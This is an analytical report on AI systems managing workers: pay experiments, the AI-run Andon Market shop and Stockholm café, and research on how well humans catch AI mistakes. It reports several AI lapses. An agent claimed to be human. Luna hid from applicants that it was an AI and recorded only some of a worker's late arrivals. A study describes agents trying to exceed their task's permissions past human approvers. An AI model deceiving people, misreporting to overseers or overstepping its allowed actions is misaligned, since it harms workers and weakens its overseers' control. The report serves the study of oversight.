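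As a manager, the AI directs the work or makes recommendations that people are supposed to follow. People had come to follow it by default because, as on the recruiting director's team, they had to justify their decisions only when they departed from its recommendations. Crew members at a chain store ignored assignments they disliked, complied for a while after an inspector complained, and then went back to their own arrangement. A supply chain analyst was less sympathetic, saying that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else." Deviating can therefore cause problems even if the AI's original decision was poor, because other people have already planned around it.

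The study is better evidence of how this pressure works than of where it arises. Lee and colleagues classified a recommendation system as a manager only if the organisation expected people to follow it and to justify not doing so. Their finding that compliance was the default with these systems therefore partly reflects that definition.

Their interviews also include a complaint that a button for rejecting a single decision would not address. One crew member wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar. He suspected that the system favoured faster workers, but to check this he needed to see weeks of assignments and the criteria behind them. He also missed talking to managers and co-workers, which he did much less since the system had arrived. Workers had used those conversations to raise problems, negotiate exceptions and learn from one another.

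### A pay cut in a Minecraft factory

Workers who think a system is treating them unfairly have a reason to speak up. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tested whether workers feel unfairness as strongly when the manager is an AI. They built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft and recruited 382 regular players as workers. In each of three ten-minute rounds, workers tried to make an iron pickaxe, which requires gathering materials and making a series of simpler items first.

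A manager watched each attempt and rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, for which the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents. Workers had already rated their own skill on the same scale. After each of the manager's ratings, they answered questions about its fairness, and in each round they reported how motivated they were.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. The first was another player who had done well in training. The second was also a human player, who saw an AI's recommendation before giving a rating. The third was that AI acting alone. It followed rules written by people and judged how quickly a worker progressed towards the pickaxe. The fourth was a different AI, a decision tree (a program that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests) trained on the judgements of experienced online workers who had watched recordings of the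 game.

| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round | Fairness and motivation compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents | Both lower |

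If every manager had accepted the workers' self-assessments, average pay would have been about 28 cents. Human managers paid close to that. The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet its workers rated their treatment as equally fair and showed no clear loss of motivation.

Dong and colleagues explain this by how people reacted to ratings that differed from their own. Under a human manager, workers who got a lower rating than they expected scored its fairness 0.72 points below those whose rating matched their self-assessment, and 1.30 points below those who got a better rating than expected. Under the rule-based AI, these gaps shrank to about 0.31 and 0.61, so perceived fairness depended less on whether a rating was better or worse than expected. The researchers think people see an algorithm as impersonal and are less likely to take a low rating from it as disrespect.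 Since workers who felt fairly treated tended to be more motivated in the next round, motivation also held up.

They cite the second group as support. In that group, human managers delivered ratings influenced by the same AI, and workers' sense of fairness again depended on whether the rating met their expectations. But these managers still rated 31% of attempts as advanced, so the comparison doesn't show how workers would have reacted if a human had given them ratings as low as the AI's.

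The ratings suggest another part of the explanation. The rule-based AI put almost everybody in the middle, where 61% of workers had put themselves, and it left fewer people with nothing than human managers did. It was not clearly more likely than human managers to rate workers below their own estimates, but it clearly differed in hardly ever rating them above. Some of the missing pay was therefore money that human managers gave to workers by rating them higher than they expected, and workers who never received such a rating had little to resent.

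The decision-tree AI was much harsher. It rated nearly half of all attempts as a beginner's, which paid nothing, and was clearly more likely than a human to rate people below their own estimate. Its workers' sense of fairness depended on those estimates about as much as it did under human managers, so its low ratings made it seem less fair. Dong and colleagues can't say whether the size of the cuts or the way it judged the work explains the difference. Both groups with an AI manager saw the same robot figure and the same label saying their manager was an AI program, so being an AI is evidently not enough to protect a manager from resentment.

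### What the experiment cannot show

Over three rounds, workers under the rule-based AI earned about 54 cents in bonuses on average, compared with 87 cents under a human. Everyone also received $7.80 for taking part, so total earnings under the AI were only about 4% lower. People may react differently to losing 40% of a wage they live on. Human managers received a fixed 50 cents per round however they rated people, so giving generous ratings did not reduce their own earnings. Managers with a wage budget might have paid less.

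The workers' average age was 26, and 70% were male. The session lasted about 40 minutes, which is too short for a grievance to build up. The workers could not talk to one another, so they could not compare ratings or organise a collective refusal. Dong and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also acknowledge that they switched off communication between human managers and workers to make the groups comparable.

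The experiment doesn't establish that the two AIs affected motivation differently. Compared with human management, motivation changed by −0.07 under the rule-based AI (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.05) and by −0.14 under the decision tree (−0.26 to −0.01). Only the second result is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the two intervals overlap too much to show a difference between the AIs. The researchers also inferred the muted emotional response from answers about fairness, without asking workers how hurt or angry they were.

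### Status, effort and outside help

Other experiments have found stronger reactions. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe five studies by Jago and others (2024), in which people felt they had lower social status under an algorithmic manager than under a human one. They took algorithmic management as a sign that their work was not complex. They also reported more negative emotions, including when dealing with a live manager built on the language model GPT-3.

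The same review covers an earlier experiment by Dong and others (2024) on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. People who worked under an AI did not differ significantly from those under a human in performance, motivation or perceived fairness. In a survey for the same study, however, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. People's general opinions of AI managers may therefore be a poor guide to how they will behave under one.

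Expecting an AI to judge their work can still change how long people spend on it. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 American volunteers to write messages encouraging donations to a food bank. They told some that a group of people would evaluate the message and others that an AI would. Volunteers who cared less about food shortages spent 36 to 40 seconds (12–14%) less on writing when they expected an AI evaluator. Those who cared more worked just as long either way. Performance pay made people work longer, but it did not close the gap in working time between AI and human evaluation.

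Volunteers appear to have made less effort mainly because they doubted the AI's competence. They also considered it less fair and less transparent, but their belief that it was worse at recognising an effective message explained much more of the difference in effort. The researchers truthfully told another group that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally moving and relatable the message was. People in this group believed this but made no more effort. A week later, the researchers told volunteers how their messages had done and invited them to write a campaign slogan. Those who got bad news from an AI put in less effort than those who got it from people, although the difference was statistically significant only among unpaid volunteers.

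Workers may also adapt to the evaluator. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. They told half the group that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the other half that a human would. Captions written for the AI averaged 251 characters, against 229 for the human, but people spent less time on each, 85 seconds instead of 94. At the same length, captions written for the AI were worse, whether humans or an AI rated them. People writing for the AI were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, judging mainly by how often they pasted text, but this did not explain the lower quality.

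A manager who looked only at volume would have seen an improvement. The experiment also shows why firms find AI evaluation attractive. The AI graded all the captions for $11.67, plus a day of programming, while three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

### When people pushed back

Wikipedia's volunteers responded very differently to a program that had authority over them. *The rise of the bot boss* (Marquardt Hill, 2026) describes a study in *MIS Quarterly* by Jason Thatcher, Nadine Ostern and three colleagues. They examined the 2010 introduction of ClueBot, which automatically removed edits it classified as vandalism. It caught about 70% of such edits, but sometimes overruled contributors who disagreed with it.

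The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval process. Contributors who objected to the bot's judgements couldn't alter the program, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could raise the matter with the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it. Its error rate fell over time.

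These volunteers had advantages that few employees have. They argued in public, so people with the same complaint could find one another. The bot still needed approval, which gave the committee a reason to listen. No contributor depended on ClueBot for wages. The case shows that complaints can improve a system when the people who receive them have the power to change it, but not that a warehouse worker or shop assistant would get the same result.

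### What the disagreement turns on

The studies measured different things. Dong and colleagues asked isolated individuals how fair their own rating was, while the Wikipedia researchers followed a public argument about a system's powers. Both reactions can occur in the same workplace. A person may not mind one low score but still object strongly after discovering that everyone's scores are low. The Minecraft workers had no way of finding that out. The Wikipedia debate was chosen for study because people objected, so it cannot be used to estimate how many others stayed silent.

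An AI manager is also likely to meet less resistance in work where its judgements look objective. Software can plausibly measure how fast a player gets to an iron pickaxe, whereas volunteers doubted that an AI could recognise a moving appeal for a food bank. But a system that looks objective can still be much stricter than its owners intended. The rule-based AI gave the top rating to only 1% of attempts, while human managers gave it to 46%, and there was no independent measure of skill to show who was right.

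The two studies' findings on effort conflict less than they first appear to. The Minecraft experiment measured motivation by asking players about enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice. Abel and colleagues measured the time people spent on a task, and found a drop only among the less committed. The Minecraft players were doing something they already enjoyed, so they may be closer to the committed volunteers.

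### Complaints as information

Overseers can learn from complaints what the system's own records may omit. Wikipedia editors know why they made a change, and warehouse workers know what happened during a gap between scans. If people stop complaining, the overseer loses this information even though the errors continue.

Suppose an AI manager gives 1,000 ratings a week, of which 50 are wrongly low. If 40% of the affected workers complain, a supervisor can investigate 20 of these errors. If workers take the ratings less personally and only 20% complain, the supervisor hears about 10. A firm that measured quality by the number of complaints would conclude that the AI had halved its errors, even though the number of errors had not changed.

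The Minecraft experiment makes this possibility more credible but doesn't prove it. The link between disappointment and perceived unfairness was about half as strong under the rule-based AI as under a human manager. But workers had no complaints procedure, so the experiment couldn't show how many would have used one. Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation" and want audits to test whether an AI suppresses the reactions that normally restrain managers.

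Even when people complain freely, their complaints are an imperfect guide to errors. Workers seldom report an overly generous rating, and some will contest an accurate one. Workers may also not know whom to complain to. In the OECD survey, 28% of the managers who used these tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, but the most common was a set of guidelines.

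When workers adapt quietly, an overseer has even less to notice. Cheon and Erickson compare warehouse workers' tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers competed to beat their quotas. The game made the job more bearable and gave them a sense of control, and it also increased the firm's output. Workers who get by this way may produce acceptable figures without ever telling a manager what is wrong with the system.

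An error that affects all workers equally is the hardest for any one of them to report. None of the 98 workers under the rule-based AI could have known that human managers were paying 60% more for the same job. The researchers knew because they had randomly assigned other workers to human managers. An employer could check for such errors by having people rate a random sample of the work and comparing their ratings with the AI's, even if no one has complained.

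## Splitting the manager from the legal employer: shops run by AI agents

A firm usually recruits, directs and pays its workers, and is legally responsible for how it treats them. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, these roles are split. Andon Labs, an AI research start-up, opened the shop in April 2026 and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, chose the staff and directs their work, but Andon Labs is their legal employer. Press reports on the shop's internal messages make it possible to follow individual decisions.

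### From vending machines to a shop

In the forerunner, Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic found Claudius good at tracking down suppliers, such as sellers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone had requested, but it was worse at making money. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. A second phase, with a better model and better tools, mostly ended the losses, but the agent was still naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

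These agents already used human labour, one task at a time. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs for help with ordering or restocking. Luna also commissioned a muralist for the shop and tried to book a painter for the front, but the painter it picked was based in Afghanistan. Unlike a muralist, who can turn down the next commission from a client they dislike, shop staff depend on the same manager every week for their shifts.

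### Who does what

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told an AI agent, Luna, to create a shop and turn a profit while spending less than $100,000, SFist (2026) reported. Luna can use a company credit card, the internet, security cameras, email and a phone line. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) likens its role to a chief executive's.

| Function | Who holds it |
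|---|---|
| Setting the overall aim and budget | Andon Labs |
| Signing the lease and bearing the losses | Andon Labs |
| Choosing the brand, stock, prices and opening hours | Luna |
| Recruiting, setting pay rates, writing the staff handbook and arranging shifts | Luna |
| Employing the workers and guaranteeing their pay | Andon Labs |
| Serving in the shop | Human workers |
| Dismissing a worker | Luna recommends; Andon Labs reviews and carries it out |

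In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. It takes broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties to "the Board". Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the company's businesses as having no human decision-makers, according to Fortune (2026). That description is hard to reconcile with a board that settles strategic questions.

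The website of Andon Market calls Luna the "Owner", but Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs fully owns the shop and that it draws no salary. The difference matters because if the shop fails, Andon Labs still has to deal with the landlord over the lease. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget.

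The workers have very little authority. The Next Web describes a visit in June by two customers who wanted to buy mugs. Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. An employee in the shop could not take cash, a card or any other payment, because nobody had authorised it. The customers spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

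### How Luna hired

Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants itself. It offered some of them work after one phone call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who were curious about the project, because they had no retail experience.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. If Luna was right, the omission led good candidates to apply for a job they might not have wanted. Applicants who didn't know Luna was an AI also had no reason to ask who their employer would be, or whom to approach if the manager made a mistake.

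Luna also set the pay. Success reported that Luna paid women $2 an hour less than a man it had hired. There are too few employees to tell whether Luna favours men in general. Luna may tend to raise its offers when people ask for more, in which case the gap could come from who negotiated. Whatever the reason, Andon Labs would have to defend the difference in court, even though Luna chose the figures.

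The same goes for working hours. Luna approved a seven-day working week that may have breached California labour law, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by The Decoder. The employee had asked to work every day in May to save for a car, according to *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) in the newsletter LobsterBlog. By granting the request, Luna exposed the legal employer to a claim for extra pay.

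### How a worker lost the job

Andon Labs announced the dismissal on 14 August 2026. Luna had written a staff handbook six days before it hired the worker. Under the handbook, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone.

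By then Luna had lost track of the handbook. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. According to Barmann, Luna agreed to let the worker buy snacks with the company card, then withdrew permission, and the worker bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the worker was about to leave the shop unattended.

Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the worker was the right fit. Luna found the rules and recommended a warning. A researcher pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the misuse of the card, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered a final written warning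 with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation to dismiss the worker and carried it out. Luna had advised telling the worker in a conversation, so a human had to deliver the news, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

The reports differ on whether Luna had given earlier warnings. The Next Web says Luna spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training. TechFeed cites an earlier Andon Labs study of this shop and its café in Stockholm, which found 27 unexcused late arrivals and no warnings. The two accounts may cover different periods. Whether Luna gave a written warning would matter a great deal to a worker contesting the dismissal, because the handbook listed one as the step before dismissal.

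### Who decided

Andon Labs held the formal authority because, as the employer, it alone could end the contract, and it was free to reject what Luna recommended. News reports nevertheless said that an AI had fired a person, which could still be true in substance if the humans had merely approved whatever Luna proposed.

Andon Labs did far more than that. It chose which worker to review and when. It also knew about earlier warnings that Luna had failed to take into account, and that information changed the recommendation from a warning to dismissal. Luna assembled the case and proposed the outcome, but the lab had the real authority on the decisive point because it had the information.

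It is less clear how hard the lab pushed. Any careful reviewer would remind a manager of a forgotten warning, but asking whether someone is really the right fit is closer to suggesting the answer. LobsterBlog says a manager at the lab made clear that the lab wanted the dismissal, but TechFeed's more detailed account does not include this. Andon Labs acknowledged its part, calling the dismissal "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

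Luna had more real authority during the months when it took no action. It let the worker arrive late repeatedly, the shop stayed shut when customers might have come, and the lab did not intervene. The need for human approval made no difference, because Luna had proposed nothing for a human to approve or refuse. A firm that requires a manager's signature on every dismissal has no control over the dismissals, warnings or pay rises that its AI never suggests. To notice when the AI has failed to act, somebody has to check the shop itself as well as the AI's proposals.

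Andon Labs also intervened more than its policy implies. According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the lab says that humans step in only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Petersson did not consider the dismissal illegal or unethical, yet the lab had started the review that led to it because it thought Luna was managing badly. Someone who read only the policy would have underestimated how much control the humans had, and at other firms a reader could easily overestimate it.

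### The same cases put to seven models

Andon Labs then gave the case to seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models recommended it more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. The lab later tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for telling users what they want to hear, and it recommended dismissal in only 20% of runs.

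Three runs per model are too few to conclude much about any one model. A model that recommends dismissal 60% of the time would do so in all three runs about one time in five. The replays also start from a case that somebody has already noticed. They show what a model recommends when it has to decide about a worker, but Luna's main failure was that for months it never reached the point of making such a decision.

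The results for hiring were more uniform. After the dismissal, Luna recommended hiring a replacement who, according to Barmann, was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. All 21 replays also favoured hiring this person, and frequent job changes counted as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models about the worker who had just left, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as did 17 of the 21 replays. The application failed only when Andon Labs insisted on at least one successful reference.

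Nobody knows how the applicant would have done in the job, so it isn't certain that the models were wrong. But their agreement is a warning for any firm that plans to have one AI check another, because a second model would almost certainly have approved Luna's choice. The decision changed because a human added a condition that the AI could not avoid by argument.

Models differ more when the interests of staff and business conflict. LobsterBlog reports that in Andon Labs' tests of such trade-offs, GLM 5.2 favored employees 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol favored the business 74% of the time. An owner who chooses the model therefore partly chooses how strict the manager will be, and the staff may not know about that choice. In April, SFist identified Luna's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. In August, The Star identified it as the newer Claude Opus 4.8, although The Next Web was still naming the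 older one. If Andon Labs did replace the model, it changed the workers' manager but kept the name Luna.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' second business is a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. The Hustle judges that Mona has mostly coped with European regulations and staffing.

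Mona handled ordering less well. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff began displaying such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

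The baristas caught these mistakes because they knew the kitchen and had to work with whatever arrived. Their pay did not depend on their AI manager, so they could also safely make fun of it. They had less reason to object when a mistake was in their favour. The two agents approved all 26 requests for time off in the period Andon Labs studied. Seven of those came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed, according to LobsterBlog. The owner learns of such errors only from the accounts or from somebody who reads the messages.

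### The accounts

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted the shop would make a profit within three months, and that the founders thought this unlikely. The founders were right, as the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 after about five months, according to LobsterBlog. This fits the loss of almost $40,000 that InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026) reports, citing *Time* magazine. The Hustle says the shop was "down $62k", but that was probably the amount left, not the amount lost.

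Luna's loss could reflect poor trading or just high rent, depending on whether the rent came out of its balance. Rent for five months would be $37,500. If Luna paid it, rent explains nearly the whole loss, and sales roughly covered Luna's other expenses. If Andon Labs paid it separately, Luna lost almost $39,000 on the rest of the business.

The dismissal had little to do with the shop's losses, since the shop was already losing money while the worker was still there. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, presents the losses as a result of the firing in its full title. Some of Luna's purchases probably added to the losses. For example, it bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spare ones on sale.

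The café was in a worse position by mid-May, having spent most of its budget of just over $21,000 and taken in about $5,700 in sales, according to Associated Press figures cited by The Hustle. The San Francisco shop had not improved by September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report by the news site SFGate that the shop had no customers, nothing useful to buy and mounting losses.

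### Would an ordinary employer get the same result?

An ordinary employer could easily copy the arrangement. Luna used a job site, a phone line and a company card to hire people. A business could give an agent the same access and remain the legal employer, even if nobody there read the agent's messages.

Andon Labs does read them, because that is its work. Even with only about three employees to watch, it took weeks to act on a worker who was late for three-quarters of their shifts. A chain with hundreds of shops could not give each worker that much attention, and its head office would know less about any one dismissal than the lab knew about this one. Its reviewers would be under more pressure to approve decisions without examining them.

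The lab also has unusual reasons for running a shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes the founders as saying they do not want a chain of AI-run shops and believe "this future is coming regardless". They never expected a profit. Barmann calls the shop a stunt and sees it mainly as marketing for the start-up. This is at least partly fair, since a strange decision by Luna that would only cost a normal shopkeeper money brings Andon Labs publicity. The lab can therefore afford to let Luna be generous and to guarantee wages whatever happens. When it opened the shop, it wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added that this was true "for now".

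That guarantee affects how people behave towards Luna. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him, and he worried more that the shop wasn't making money. But InternetUA quotes another worker, Felix Carson, as saying that the arrangement sickened him and that he was there because he needed the job. Two opinions can't show how most people would feel, but neither man was working for an AI that could stop his pay.

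Luna's leniency is also a poor guide to what its successors will do. Petersson said that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner, so this case doesn't support the fear that an AI boss would be harsher. But he also warned that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless and to follow goals. An agent that pursued profit harder than Luna might remember every late arrival and propose a dismissal as soon as its handbook allowed. The legal employer would then have to notice which of many well-documented recommendations it should refuse, the opposite of the task Andon Labs had in August.

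## How well people catch an AI's mistakes

Suppose an AI manager proposes a formal warning for a warehouse worker whose record shows three late arrivals in a month, but the clock-in terminal was broken on one of those mornings. A supervisor sees the proposal in a queue of 40 and can approve or reject it. To stop the mistake, the supervisor must notice that this proposal needs a closer look, understand what the AI based it on, judge whether the worker deserves a warning, be able to reject the proposal, and be willing to do so. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of going right, the supervisor would stop only about a third of such mistakes.

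In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) borrow a similar list from Sterz and others, in which effective overseers have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly.

### Noticing

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two resulting errors, errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. A supervisor who approves the mistaken warning makes an error of commission. Andon Labs made something closer to an error of omission when it took weeks to act on lateness that its AI manager had mostly failed to record.

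In Dell'Acqua's model, people decide how much to check by weighing the effort against the likely benefit. Psychologists put more weight on attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed automation bias to how people divide limited attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

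Repetition makes this worse. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, used to ask most users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

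The testers worked in a test environment, where a careless click could not damage anything of their own, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check. Even so, most testers approved the command although they could read it first.

Some mistakes are not visible on the screen. To recognise them, a supervisor needs situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is going on in the workplace. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people lose this awareness when they go from taking part in a process to watching it. A supervisor who used to stand by the door at the start of a shift would have known about the broken terminal, but might never find out if they only read proposals.

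### Understanding

A supervisor who stops to check the right proposal may still have too little information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but its request showed a command without its effects on the files. For example, someone who approves running a short setup script also approves whatever the script contains. A proposal that reads "three late arrivals: issue warning" has the same weakness, since it leaves out how the system knows when people arrived.

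More information helps only if people have time to use it. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops explored how people experienced the task, so they can't show which approach would catch the most errors.

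Professionals also take shortcuts when they check an AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Most studies would miss such habits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight consists largely of theory and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks.

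### Forming a view

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, can make it hard for people to think of a different answer once they have seen an AI's. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers to questions it was unsure about. Seeing these answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, but brought no significant benefit on the 76 it had got wrong, where their help was most needed.

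Experts can also abandon a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on medical experts who judged whether more than 25% of the cells in tissue samples were tumour cells. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched from their initial answer to the AI's. This corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560). An expert can make this mistake only after starting with the right answer and then getting wrong advice from the AI, so the rate among those cases must have been higher. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, but it did make the resulting estimates less accurate.

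*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the AI's advice properly. We should therefore be cautious about applying the results to professionals, though they may apply better to a supervisor with 40 proposals to clear before lunch than to a doctor considering one patient.

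### Being able and willing to refuse

A supervisor who disagrees with the AI needs a way to act on that disagreement. The bank managers in Lee and colleagues' interviews largely lacked one. The supervisor also needs to see the decision in time, because a warning can't be stopped if the system sends it before the supervisor opens the queue.

Refusing an AI's proposal can also hurt the person who does it. Rejecting a proposal may mean phoning the warehouse, writing a justification and falling behind, while approving it takes a second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding must not harm a person's career, which is hard to guarantee where an employer measures how many cases people process.

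People approve many bad actions even when refusing is easy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent repeatedly tried to do more than its task allowed. People who had to decide on each action approved 96 of 238 such attempts, or 40.3%. They still did far better than Anthropic's testers. One possible reason is that each of them faced seven bad requests, whereas each tester faced one, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. Someone supervising an AI manager that is usually right would, like the testers, rarely see a bad request.

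### When people and AI do better together

To find out whether human review improves decisions, researchers have to compare human-AI combinations with both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) did this by pooling more than 100 experiments. On average, the combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

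People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A likely reason is that people who are better than the AI at a task can tell which of its suggestions to reject. The type of task also mattered. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the gains came in creating things and the losses in making decisions, which include approving or rejecting a warning.

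*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people working alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. These experiments supplied only 171 of the 1,955 results, and results varied widely.

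Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky directly tested one way of dividing the work. They asked people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true and paid a bonus for each correct answer. The AI, GPT-4o, gave a probability that each statement was true.

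In a first experiment with 1,501 people, the researchers compared human and AI accuracy at each probability the AI gave. When the AI put the probability at 50%, it could do no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. People were more accurate than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow it. The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

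| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People who do not see the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident; otherwise people who do not see its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident; otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

People working with the AI were about as accurate as the AI alone, and slightly more accurate in the first experiment, at 73.5%. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leaving the rest to people was more accurate than either, and it cut human time per statement by more than half, averaged over all statements. Under this division, showing people the AI's probability made almost no difference.

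These participants followed the AI too little, the opposite of automation bias, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. When they declared a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. In an earlier experiment with radiologists, the problem was distrust of the AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) still reached a similar conclusion about design, that it is usually best to give a case to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI.

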